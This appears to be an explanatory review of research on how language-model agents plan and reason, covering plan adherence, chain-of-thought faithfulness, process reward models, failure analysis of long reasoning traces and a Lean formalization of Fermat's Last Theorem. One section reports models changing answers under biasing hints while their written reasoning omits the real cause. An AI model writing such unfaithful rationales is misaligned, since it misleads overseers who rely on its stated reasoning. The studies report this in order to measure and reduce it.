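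| Tasks | Attempts that kept to the plan, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22% to 27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28% to 45% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% to 25% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42% to 68% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repairs.

On household tasks, Gemma followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But if Gemma had the same chance of following each step in the longer plans as in the shorter ones, it would have followed roughly 36% of them, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop.

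These percentages are rough, because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who checked 100 household attempts agreed modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well. Dropping a step can also be sensible, for instance if the object turns out to be somewhere else.

Oota and colleagues then used a separate program for each planning method, so the agent had to carry out its plan in the intended form. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded.

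| Setup | Household tasks | Software repairs | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Hierarchical program for every task | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search program for every task | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Program for the mode the model chose | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

Including a plan in the prompt made little difference, but enforcing one helped a great deal on household tasks. This fits Park and Kwon's finding that execution is the main difficulty there. But the hierarchical plans averaged about 13 steps, compared with about 4 for sequential plans, so part of the gain may come from better decomposition. The search program also had the advantage of several attempts, though on household tasks it still scored 12 to 38 points higher than three ordinary attempts with the same model picking the best one.

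On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded less than 6% of the time in every setup, so enforcing a plan is no general cure.

The models were poor at choosing how to plan. Their choices did no better than a policy that picked each mode equally often but ignored the task. Using the best single mode for everything nearly always worked better. Choosing well may not help much, though, because on three of the four sets, retrying the best single mode three times did about as well as an ideal choice among all four modes.

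Plans that look better are also not much more likely to work. Gemma rated the household plans from 0 to 3, and its ratings correlated only weakly with success (0.18 at most). DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and led to success 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Even so, these results are a reason for caution about any study that decides from a planner's plans whether it is at fault.

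### Whether the written steps produce the answer

An agent's actions show whether it has followed its plan. With an ordinary chain of thought, a reader can often compare the text only with the answer. The model may have reached that answer another way and written plausible steps to go with it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They added something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". Models changed their answers without mentioning the suggestion or the pattern, so their chains of thought left out part of the real cause. Models also justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

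*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

In the first method, the model writes an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it writes sub-questions and answers them one after another in the same text. For example, it asks when The Shins and Paramore formed, and answers 1996 and 2004. In the third, the model lists the sub-questions, then answers each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question or the other sub-questions. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model first inserts that answer into it. A final prompt combines the original question with all the sub-questions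 and answers.

| | Ordinary chain | Chain of sub-questions | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, so separating the sub-questions lost about two-thirds of the chain's benefit. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and then repeated them instead of rewording them.

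In return, the answer depended more on the written steps. The researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed more than three times as often with separate contexts as with an ordinary chain. This measure is imperfect because a model that notices and corrects the mistake will also keep its answer, so some of the ordinary chain's apparent unfaithfulness could be error correction.

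The test with a suggested answer avoids that problem. A separate copy of the model that is asked only when Paramore formed doesn't receive the user's suggested answer. The suggestion is still in the context when the model writes the sub-questions and combines the results, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Subtracting the losses from the original scores gives about 73% for separate contexts and 65% for an ordinary chain, so using separate contexts, originally the less accurate method, is more accurate when the user is wrong.

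The chain of sub-questions lost even more accuracy than the ordinary chain. Writing sub-questions therefore wasn't enough to protect the model from the suggestion. The protection seems to have come from hiding the suggestion from the copies of the model that answered the sub-questions. When the bias was a run of worked examples whose answer was always "A", all three methods lost about the same amount of accuracy.

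Cai and colleagues found that separate contexts improved accuracy, by 5.5 points when Qwen3-32B filled every role. This is compatible with Radhakrishnan and colleagues' result, because their model had no search tool and separating contexts mostly removed useful information. A model that searches fills its context with long passages, so giving each search its own context removes a lot of clutter.

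### Newer models and answers without written steps

Later studies suggest that reasoning models depend on their written steps more for some problems than for others. When He and colleagues erased chains of thought, they found that models depend on them strongly for hard mathematics. But a model can use its chain of thought and still leave something important out of its answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did with contradictory premises.

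Models may not need written steps to answer short factual questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested whether models could answer without writing anything first. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

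The best scores came from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers are unrelated to the question, but adding them raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60%, presumably by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit when LaMDA wrote a row of dots. A chain of thought might therefore help newer models partly because of its length, whatever its steps contain.

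Models may also skip a step that seems essential. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate fact in the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while it answered directly. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't show up at all, even though the answer was right. A written step naming the director would have been a reasonable explanation of the answer, but it might not have described how the model found it.

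Models have a limited ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In Greenblatt's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. If one of these models answers a four-step question correctly after writing out the look-ups, it very probably needed to write them out.

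## Long reasoning traces labelled step by step

If a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, one bad step can make that answer wrong. In 2022, chains of thought were short enough that researchers could look for bad steps by reading them. A reasoning model's trace, its complete chain of thought for one question, can have hundreds of steps, many of which check, repeat or withdraw earlier ones. Researchers now split these traces into steps and label each one to count the errors and examine what the model did after making them.

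### Cutting a trace and judging its steps

The boundaries between steps are partly arbitrary. The simplest method is to split the text at blank lines, but some models put a blank line after every short remark, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. Dividing a trace into more steps lowers the share of steps that are wrong even if the errors are the same, so error rates from studies that divide traces differently aren't comparable.

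The labels can come from people, from another language model that checks each step, or from a process reward model, a model trained to score steps. Process reward models are often small, so they take little compute to run, but they usually need labelled steps to learn from. People wrote the labels in PRM800K, a widely used training set. To avoid the expense of human labelling, a model can instead finish the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is how often the final answer is right. These scores are misleading when a model recovers from a bad step or reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

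A step can also follow logically from the previous one and still give a false result. For example, a model may conclude that x = 2 when x is really 3, and then write 2x = 4.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by asking only for the first error. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models to mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A language model first re-divided each solution so that every step was one complete piece of reasoning. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics then each marked the first wrong step or accepted the whole solution. If they disagreed, up to two more reviewed it, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three reviewers agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the test may leave out some of the hardest cases.

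In one problem, the model had to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracted 360° to get 208°. In its third step it wrote that cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and so arrived at cos 28°. The right answer is 152. The third step is the first error, and the test doesn't cover any later steps.

Among solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, close to the 2 in 50 that Wei and colleagues had found by hand, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. Not all of these right answers came from luck, because the annotators could also count a missing justification as an error.

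A model's score on ProcessBench combines its accuracy on faulty solutions, a, with its accuracy on correct ones, b, as 2ab / (a + b). A model that accepts every solution therefore scores zero. In *GPRM* (2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compare two recent process reward models with the models from the original study:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five public process reward models (2024) | 26.6 to 42.1 |
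| Zheng and colleagues' own, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model | 71.5 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion parameters | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters (2026) | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (2024) | 87.9 |

Small process reward models have improved greatly, but they still trail a general reasoning model from 2024. Their training labels seem to be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the public models had done badly because some had learned from automatic scores instead of human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that step labels remain particularly important on this test. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that learned without step labels and scored 8 to 14 points higher than a language model prompted to judge.

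Another difficulty is that a scorer that catches more errors can also reject more correct solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, after further training, a 7-billion-parameter scorer found 58.5% of first errors on olympiad problems, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%.

Most scorers also judge a step without reading the later steps. When Zhang and colleagues tested a scorer this way, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases and placed it at the wrong step in 37.6%. Letting the scorer read the later steps cut the rate of misplaced errors to 15.7%. Much of the improvement came from detours, which look like mistakes until the model uses them in later steps.

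ProcessBench is still in use, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting scores of this kind alongside final-answer accuracy. But the solutions in ProcessBench average only five to nine steps and come mostly from models that don't explore and backtrack at length.

### Where a small model's traces go wrong

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined longer traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. They split the traces into segments at blank lines, and Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, labelled each segment valid or invalid. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from the right answer. People checked the quality of the labels.

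More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of a trace. A failure begins wherever an invalid segment follows a valid one, so a trace can contain several, and the figure includes later errors as well as first ones. The percentage also depends on how long the model continues after its mistake. An error in segment 20 comes halfway through a trace of 40 segments, but only a fifth of the way through a trace of 100. Wrong traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because the model kept writing after the error, and that extra length alone would make errors look early.

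In 43.5% of the traces, exactly one segment was invalid. A single invalid segment can still affect much of a trace, because later segments can follow correctly from its false result, like 2x = 4 in the example above. The researchers call a long stretch of plausible reasoning after an error an "epistemic spiral".

They also had the model continue several times from the last valid segment before a failure. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The model could therefore solve some of these problems from that point, even though its original continuation failed. But starting over would also sometimes work, so it is unclear how much the valid beginning helped. The share of traces recovered would probably also rise with more attempts.

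Failures tended to begin where the model's uncertainty was high, meaning that its probability was spread over many possible next tokens. Zhu and colleagues used this signal in a method called GUARD. When uncertainty is unusually high at the start of a segment, GUARD generates three short continuations, one beginning with "Wait" and another with "Let me reconsider", and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty. Near the end of the token budget, it ends the chain of thought as soon as the model writes "Wait".

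Across eight sets of problems, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the forced ending, accuracy reached only 53.0%. Traces were limited to 10,000 tokens, so much of the gain may have come from making the model finish in time rather than from repairing early errors.

In one of the paper's examples, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked for the wavelength of light that an atom emits in a certain transition. It made no early error and correctly calculated 4.49 cm, but then rejected this as far too long for an atom and kept changing units and constants until it ran out of tokens. A label can distinguish this kind of failure from a false deduction only if it records what the model had already established when it changed course.

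### A trace as a tree

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps such a record. They applied it to the Game of 24, planning problems such as Blocksworld, and ZebraLogic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. Their main results are for Qwen3-8B. A sample of 120 traces averaged about 390 steps each.

ARBOR works in three stages:

1. A parser, which is itself a language model, classifies what each step does. The step might derive a result, assume something, check a result, rule something out or give an answer. The parser also puts the content into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same statement.
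2. An ordinary program arranges the results in a tree. An assumption opens a branch, and the results that depend on it go below it. The program can also work out whether a branch can still lead to a correct solution.
3. Eleven rules compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step. Leaving a branch that could still succeed counts as a failure, for instance, while leaving one that could not is justified.

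The table follows part of one ZebraLogic trace, in which the model splits the puzzle into two cases.

| Step | What the model does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Opens case 1 and case 2 | Case split |
| 68 | Derives a result | Ordinary deduction |
| 86 | Leaves case 2, which could still succeed | Premature abandonment |
| 87–88 | Derives the result of step 68 again in other words | Repetition |
| 90 | Contradicts the assumption behind case 1 | Unsupported deduction |
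| 112 | Rules out case 1 | Correct rejection |
| 113 | Leaves case 1 | Justified switch |

Steps 86 and 113 both use words typical of a change of direction, so a program that searches for such words would flag both. Only the state of the branch distinguishes them. A process reward model missed the contradiction at step 90 and flagged step 112, where the language model correctly gave up case 1. A program that compares the wording of nearby passages matched step 88 to a summary of the clues at step 53, so it missed that step 88 repeats step 68.

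The Game of 24 gives a simpler example of premature abandonment. With the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, Qwen3-8B started with the idea of multiplying 12 by 2 and tried to make the 2. After a few steps it switched to 12 − 8 = 4, although 8 − 7 + 1 = 2 would have solved the problem.

### Which failures cost answers and which cost tokens

Li and colleagues compared traces of similar length on the same type of problem to measure how strongly each failure was associated with a wrong answer. They report this as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. For example, if 20% of traces without a given failure end in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.9 implies that about 42% of traces with it do.

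They also measured the share of a trace that each failure affected. If the model left a branch or subgoal too early, the affected part is everything it wrote until it returned, or until the end if it never did. For an unsupported deduction, it is mainly the later work that builds on the false result. The table shows eight of the eleven rules.

| Failure | What the model does | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Median share of trace affected |
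|---|---|---|---|
| Premature finalization | Gives an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 10.1 | 4.9% |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its own results don't allow | 2.9 | 2.6% |
| False verdict | Misjudges a check | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| False rejection | Rules out a branch that could still succeed | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a branch that could still succeed | 1.1 | 20.8% |
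| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal | 1.2 | 46.7% |
| Re-derivation | Derives the same result again | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Redundant re-verification | Checks the same result again without new information | 0.4 | 0.3% |

The association behind the odds ratio of 10.1 is largely a matter of definition, as the researchers note, because the rule detects answers that fail a test of correctness. When they counted only answers that the model proposed partway through and later revised, the odds ratio fell to 2.1. It fell to 1.4 when they compared attempts at the same problem, a difference that could be due to chance.

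The evidence on infeasible derivations is stronger. Their odds ratio was 4.6 among attempts at the same problem, so hard problems alone don't explain the association. In the Game of 24, 65% of wrong answers depended on an infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of right ones. In one trace with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model calculated 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its check flagged the unused 4 but not the repeated 8.

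On ZebraLogic, the model never checked 59% of its infeasible derivations, and its first check wrongly passed another 36%. In one puzzle, it established that Bob couldn't live in house 5, but four steps later it started a new case with Carol in house 6, put Bob in house 5, and never flagged the contradiction.

These are execution errors, because the model was pursuing a reasonable line and made a false deduction. Dropping a promising branch is closer to a decomposition error. It had little association with wrong answers because the model often returned to the branch or found another route. The model returned to 71% of the branches it had abandoned in the Game of 24, but only 22% in the planning problems. Some of the tokens it generated elsewhere also led to the answer.

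Some models also keep searching after they have solved the problem. Depending on the task, about a sixth to a third of Qwen3-8B's failed traces contained a complete correct solution. In the Game of 24, more than half of these traces ended in a wrong answer, and about a third ran out of tokens.

Repetition did the least harm. Traces with redundant checks were less likely to end in a wrong answer, perhaps because models check most when they already have a good solution. Cutting the repetition would also have let few of the traces that ran out of tokens finish. For 441 such traces where another attempt at the same problem had finished, the researchers estimated that removing every step with a failure label would have let only 2% finish. Those traces had used many more tokens on dead ends, which are ordinary reasoning in branches that could no longer lead to a solution.

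Making words such as "alternatively" less likely, a common remedy for premature abandonment, would suppress many sensible changes of direction. Half of the switches with such words left a branch that was already dead, and only about 3% fell on a step that ARBOR had labelled as premature abandonment.

### How reliable ARBOR's labels are

Four language researchers judged samples of the steps that ARBOR and simpler methods flagged. In the table, precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the researchers confirmed. Recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged.

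| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Premature abandonment | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| Premature abandonment | Words such as "alternatively" | 27% | 62% |
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| Repetition | Similar wording nearby | 62% | 45% |

The comparison on unsupported deductions favours ARBOR in several ways. The process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, specializes in mathematics, but here it had to score logic puzzles and plans. ARBOR also had the rules and could work out which steps were possible. In addition, 35 of the 44 confirmed errors came from the samples of steps that ARBOR had flagged, which raises its recall. These advantages don't explain the large gap in precision as easily, which was 78% for ARBOR and 9% for the reward model.

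ARBOR has no such lead on the other two failures. Premature abandonment is hard even for people to judge, because the text rarely makes clear whether the branch could have succeeded. In some cases the researchers could decide only after seeing the program's record of that branch. Because precision is low, the figures for abandoned branches are less reliable than those for infeasible derivations.

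The parser is another source of error. It matched the reference labels on at least 89% of steps, counting some harmless disagreements as matches, but Li and colleagues developed it using the same traces. A misread step can also put a false result into the tree and affect the labels of later steps.

### How later steps lose contact with earlier ones

About three quarters of the infeasible derivations broke a constraint that the model had set within the previous ten steps. That constraint was still in its context, so the model evidently failed to use it. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this failure inside open-weight reasoning models.

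When a model predicts a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A large weight doesn't always have much effect on the prediction, so the researchers multiplied each weight by how sensitive the prediction was to it. They then averaged the results over whole steps to map how strongly each step depended on the question and on every earlier step.

They compared correct and wrong traces for the same problems and found two differences. In the network's first layers, wrong traces depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours and made little use of the question. In the last layers, the final answer in wrong traces depended mainly on its own text and the last few steps, and less on the rest of the chain. *The Deterministic Horizon*, by contrast, had attributed errors to attention that was spread too widely.

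Neither difference proves a cause. Wrong traces tend to be longer, as Zhu and colleagues found, and length alone could weaken the links to early steps. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the computation to see whether accuracy improved. Their method, StepFlow, makes two changes while the model is writing:

- In the first quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum share of attention, at most 15%, for the question while the model reasons, and for the chain of thought while the model writes its final answer.
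- In the last quarter, it adds a small part of the previous step's internal representation to the start of the next step.

StepFlow improved all six model setups tested on every set of problems, but the gains varied widely. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 exam. StepFlow took about a third more time per token. Averaged over both exams, it raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while using a similar amount of extra computing for longer chains of thought raised it by 1.2.

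In one AIME problem, the model had to find the largest value of a sum. It correctly worked out the two parts as 300 cos θ − 468 sin θ and 24 cos θ + 36 sin θ, but dropped the 36 sin θ when it added them and eventually answered 593 instead of 540. This was close to a joining error, since the model made the mistake while combining two correct parts. With StepFlow, it kept the term and got the right answer.

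Xu and colleagues attribute this repair to the first change, which they think kept the model's attention on the earlier derivation. But they describe that change as protecting attention to the question during the chain of thought, and the missing term was in an earlier step. The second change may have helped, or the new trace may have differed by chance. They call the causal link suggestive, not formally proved.

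They also classified the original mistakes on AIME problems that models got right only with StepFlow. On average, 72% involved losing an intermediate result or forgetting a premise, and only 10% to 14% involved a wrong approach. These shares cover only the errors StepFlow repaired, so they may not reflect how common each type is overall. The paper gives the number of repaired problems as 60, but that is the total in the two exams, so the real number must be smaller.

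StepFlow can't repair a bad decomposition. In one problem, the model wrongly considered only rhombuses aligned with the axes. StepFlow gave it better access to its earlier steps, which made it follow that assumption more consistently.

### Whether the strongest models fail in the same way

The largest model in these three studies of long traces has 32 billion parameters, and the figures on where failures begin come from a model with 1.5 billion. Much stronger models may make their mistakes later, detect them more often, or fail mostly on problems where they never find a workable approach. The 85% figure in particular may not hold for reasoning models in general.

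Li and colleagues compared model sizes by giving the same problems to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Infeasible derivations became rarer from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but not from 8 to 32 billion. The rates of branch abandonment and premature answers didn't measurably change at either step.

The share of planning problems solved rose from 25.6% with 8 billion parameters to 57.1% with 32 billion, even though most of these failures remained about as frequent per step. All three models belong to one family and are far less capable than systems such as Gemini 3 Pro, which solved Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks.

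Some of the failures also appear in stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept searching after it had solved an easy puzzle, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found invalid proof steps in recent models. Neither finding measures how often such failures occur in long everyday traces.

Outside researchers can't easily measure those rates, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw chains of thought. Even with access, someone would have to judge the steps. Gemini 3 Pro could label the work of a 1.5-billion-parameter model partly because it was so much more capable, but no such model exists to label the work of the strongest models. Human experts already struggled to agree on olympiad solutions by the models of 2024. ARBOR's program can decide which branches can succeed without a stronger judge, but it works only for puzzles whose possible solutions a computer can search. Li and colleagues exclude mathematical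 proofs and open-ended reasoning, where it is often unclear whether a line of thought can still succeed.

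## The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language that lets a computer check whether each step is valid. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used one such language, Lean, to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The agents had to split a very long argument into thousands of smaller statements themselves, whereas people had fixed the subtasks in advance for the million-move Tower of Hanoi.

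### Lemmas as subtasks

A Lean proof is written precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. The writer can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and fill it later. A proof is complete only when it has no gaps and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one, so it is a kind of subtask. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One suitable lemma is that n² and n are always both even or both odd. The goal follows because the sum of two even numbers or two odd numbers is even. Lean can check that the goal follows from the lemma before anyone has proved the lemma.

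The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform built around this idea. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof-sketch as a proof that relies on other statements, some of which may be unproved. When Lean accepts a sketch, it confirms that proving the lemmas (the subtasks) is enough to prove the theorem, which rules out a joining error. Lean does not check whether the lemmas are true or easier to prove than the theorem. For example, it would accept a sketch that proves n² + n is even from the lemma "n² and n are both even", although the lemma is false for n = 3.

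This happened in a smaller project on the platform to prove the sensitivity conjecture, which is about networks. One agent's sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

Prove2Me stores the statements as a graph that links each theorem to the lemmas its proof uses. An agent can pick an unproved statement and work on it without reading the rest of the project. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so a lemma can't change while other proofs depend on it.

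### Eleven days in August

According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of agents, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the statements and proved them. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The proofs of those theorems contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The whole proof is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. About 3% of the proved theorems went unused, but that figure leaves out statements the agents abandoned before proving.

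People wrote no mathematics and no Lean except for the one-line statement of the goal. But they occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, so the agents didn't choose the order of work entirely by themselves.

The eleven days don't include several earlier attempts that failed. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents made some progress in those attempts but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that the agents also duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

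Anthropic credits the later success to moving to Prove2Me, where the agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. This is plausible, because the graph recorded the decomposition independently of any agent's memory. But Anthropic doesn't report a controlled comparison, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in their own projects they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

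### What came from published proofs

The overall strategy came from mathematicians. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after repairing a gap with Richard Taylor. The agents followed a version by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A counterexample with a prime exponent p would define an equation called the Frey curve.
2. Mazur's theorem shows that a certain algebraic object attached to this curve can't be broken into simpler parts.
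3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. This part starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem.
4. Ribet's theorem then implies that a modular form of a very simple type exists. There are no forms of that type, so there is no counterexample.

The opening reduction follows a blueprint from Imperial College London, where Kevin Buzzard leads a separate project to formalize the theorem by writing its proof in Lean. The agents also adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard explains that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and that the earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes. He compiled and checked the agents' proof himself. As far as he can tell, it follows the early literature faithfully and adds no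 new mathematics.

The run is therefore a better test of designing lemmas than of inventing a strategy. Even some of the lemmas have close counterparts in the literature. In one excerpt from its reasoning, Claude tries to recall how certain published results handle the prime 5. But published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious and cite other theorems without proving them, so the agents had to supply the missing steps and proofs.

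They also had to decide how general to make each result. They proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the Langlands–Tunnell theorems only in the special cases the argument needs. This made the subtasks smaller but still sufficient for the proof.

No single agent seems to have needed to understand the whole argument. After the Mazur part was complete, a human reviewer's remark led one agent to reread the statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had followed. It was one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that the agent thought people usually cite.

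### Mistakes in the plan and how agents repaired them

On day 3, Claude was working on a step about functions written as infinite series in a variable q. Its planned route relied on a claim that, for every function in a certain family, the denominators in the series stay below some limit. Another agent pointed out a counterexample, 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime and j is a standard function whose series begins with 1/q. Ignoring the later terms of j, this equals

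q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …,

so the denominators grow without limit. Claude checked the example and dropped the route, noting that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. This was a decomposition error, because the route depended on a claim that nobody could have proved.

On day 4, a lemma that another agent had estimated would take days turned out to be much harder. Claude noticed that proving it required Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Claude found a shortcut for the Frey curve, but not for the wider class of curves that the lemma covered. The lemma was hard because it was more general than this use required.

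A day later, Claude found an unnecessary dependency in its plan. It was proving that a certain space of functions has finite dimension, meaning that a finite number of functions can be combined to make all the others. It had just argued that an operator on such functions is compact, a strong technical property, when it saw that an argument by the mathematician Roger Godement gives the result without compactness. Godement's argument shows that no function in the space has a value larger than a constant C times its overall size, so the dimension is at most C² times the volume of the region in question, which is finite. Claude could remove the dependency but still had to prove compactness, because another part of the proof needed it.

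On day 7, the number of proved theorems linked to the final theorem fell because the agents had changed the connections in the graph. Anthropic says no work was lost but doesn't explain why the agents made the change. They may have repaired an error or found a better route. Either way, they were still revising how they broke down the proof after proving more than 10,000 theorems.

The agents' choice of route also depended on what they had already proved. On day 9, Claude considered proving a divisibility result by counting the zeros of a function on a circle, which it called "a beautiful route". The counting theorem it needed wasn't available, so it went back to its original plan. On day 10, a reviewer noticed that a statement Claude had expected to be fairly hard followed in a few lines from two lemmas the agents had already proved.

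False lemmas kept turning up until the last day. On day 11, one passed a review because the reviewing agent argued a case in general terms instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone started trying to prove the lemma.

About an hour and a half before the end of the run, Claude discovered that it had wrongly approved another lemma. It had cancelled a factor r from both sides of an equation, which isn't always valid for the objects involved. The same problem occurs on a 12-hour clock, where doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2. Less than three hours earlier, Claude had made a similar mistake in its own work on a different lemma and corrected it without help.

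Lean rejects faulty proofs, so no false lemma could end up in the finished proof. But it could not have caught these false lemmas directly, because failing to prove a lemma doesn't show whether it is false or just hard. In most of the published cases, another agent found the problem, which saved provers from spending time on an impossible task.

### Misjudged difficulty and selected excerpts

The agents often misjudged how long their subtasks would take. They had underestimated the lemma on day 4, but the published estimates for larger parts of the proof were far too high:

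| Part of the proof | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of Mazur's theorem, on the morning of day 5 | 1 to 3 weeks | Finished that evening |
| Ribet's theorem | Months | Finished on day 11 |
| One step of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on day 10 | Weeks | Finished in 2 hours 16 minutes |

The last of these went quickly mostly because Claude had written a proof two days earlier that already contained the hard part in another form. The estimates may have been based on how long such work takes people, but this isn't clear from the excerpts.

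The excerpts show Claude's actual reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of error was. Claude picked most of them from important moments or places where its reaction was notable, and Anthropic decided what to publish. Most end with a problem solved or a mistake corrected, so they probably make the reasoning look more successful than a random sample would. Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

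### What Lean doesn't check

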